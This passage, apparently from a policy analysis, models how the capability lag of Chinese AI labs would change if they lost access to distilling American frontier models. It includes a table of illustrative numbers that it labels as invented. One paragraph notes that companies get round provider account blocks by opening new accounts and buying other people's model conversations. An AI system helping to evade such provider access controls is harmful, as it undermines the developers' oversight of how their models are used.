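The two sides predict different things if followers lose their American teachers. If distillation is the core of their progress, they should advance more slowly from then on, and the lag should keep growing. Suppose that the frontier advances at a steady rate and a cut-off follower advances at a fraction r of that rate. Its lag after t months is

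L(t) = L₀ + (1 − r) × t

where L₀ is the lag at the start. If distillation mainly supplies starting examples that followers could get elsewhere, the lag should rise once, while they build a substitute, and then stay the same. The table starts from a lag of six months, and its other numbers are invented.

| Effect of losing access | At once | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
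| Follower advances half as fast | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Follower advances at 80% of the speed | 6 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 10.8 |
| A single delay of 2 months | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the follower lastingly lost half its speed, the effect would show up within a year. But a lasting loss of a fifth would look almost the same after 12 months as a single two-month delay, especially since estimates of the current lag range from 4 to 8 months depending on the test.

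Followers haven't lost access in this way. Providers block more accounts than they used to, but companies open new ones and can buy other people's conversations with the models. The lag on cyber tests has looked longer since the summer, but the tests differ and American companies released stronger models in the meantime, so restrictions on distillation may not be the cause.

A complete cut would affect more than distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its internal software. If MiniMax lost that tool, its engineers might work more slowly, and the lag could grow even if its models had learned nothing from Claude's answers.

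CNAS says that measuring distillation's effect directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. The runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the training data. CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments instead. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI investigate how much distillation contributes to dangerous capabilities. CAISI could take two copies of an open base model, fine-tune only one on a frontier model's answers, and then give both the same RL budget.
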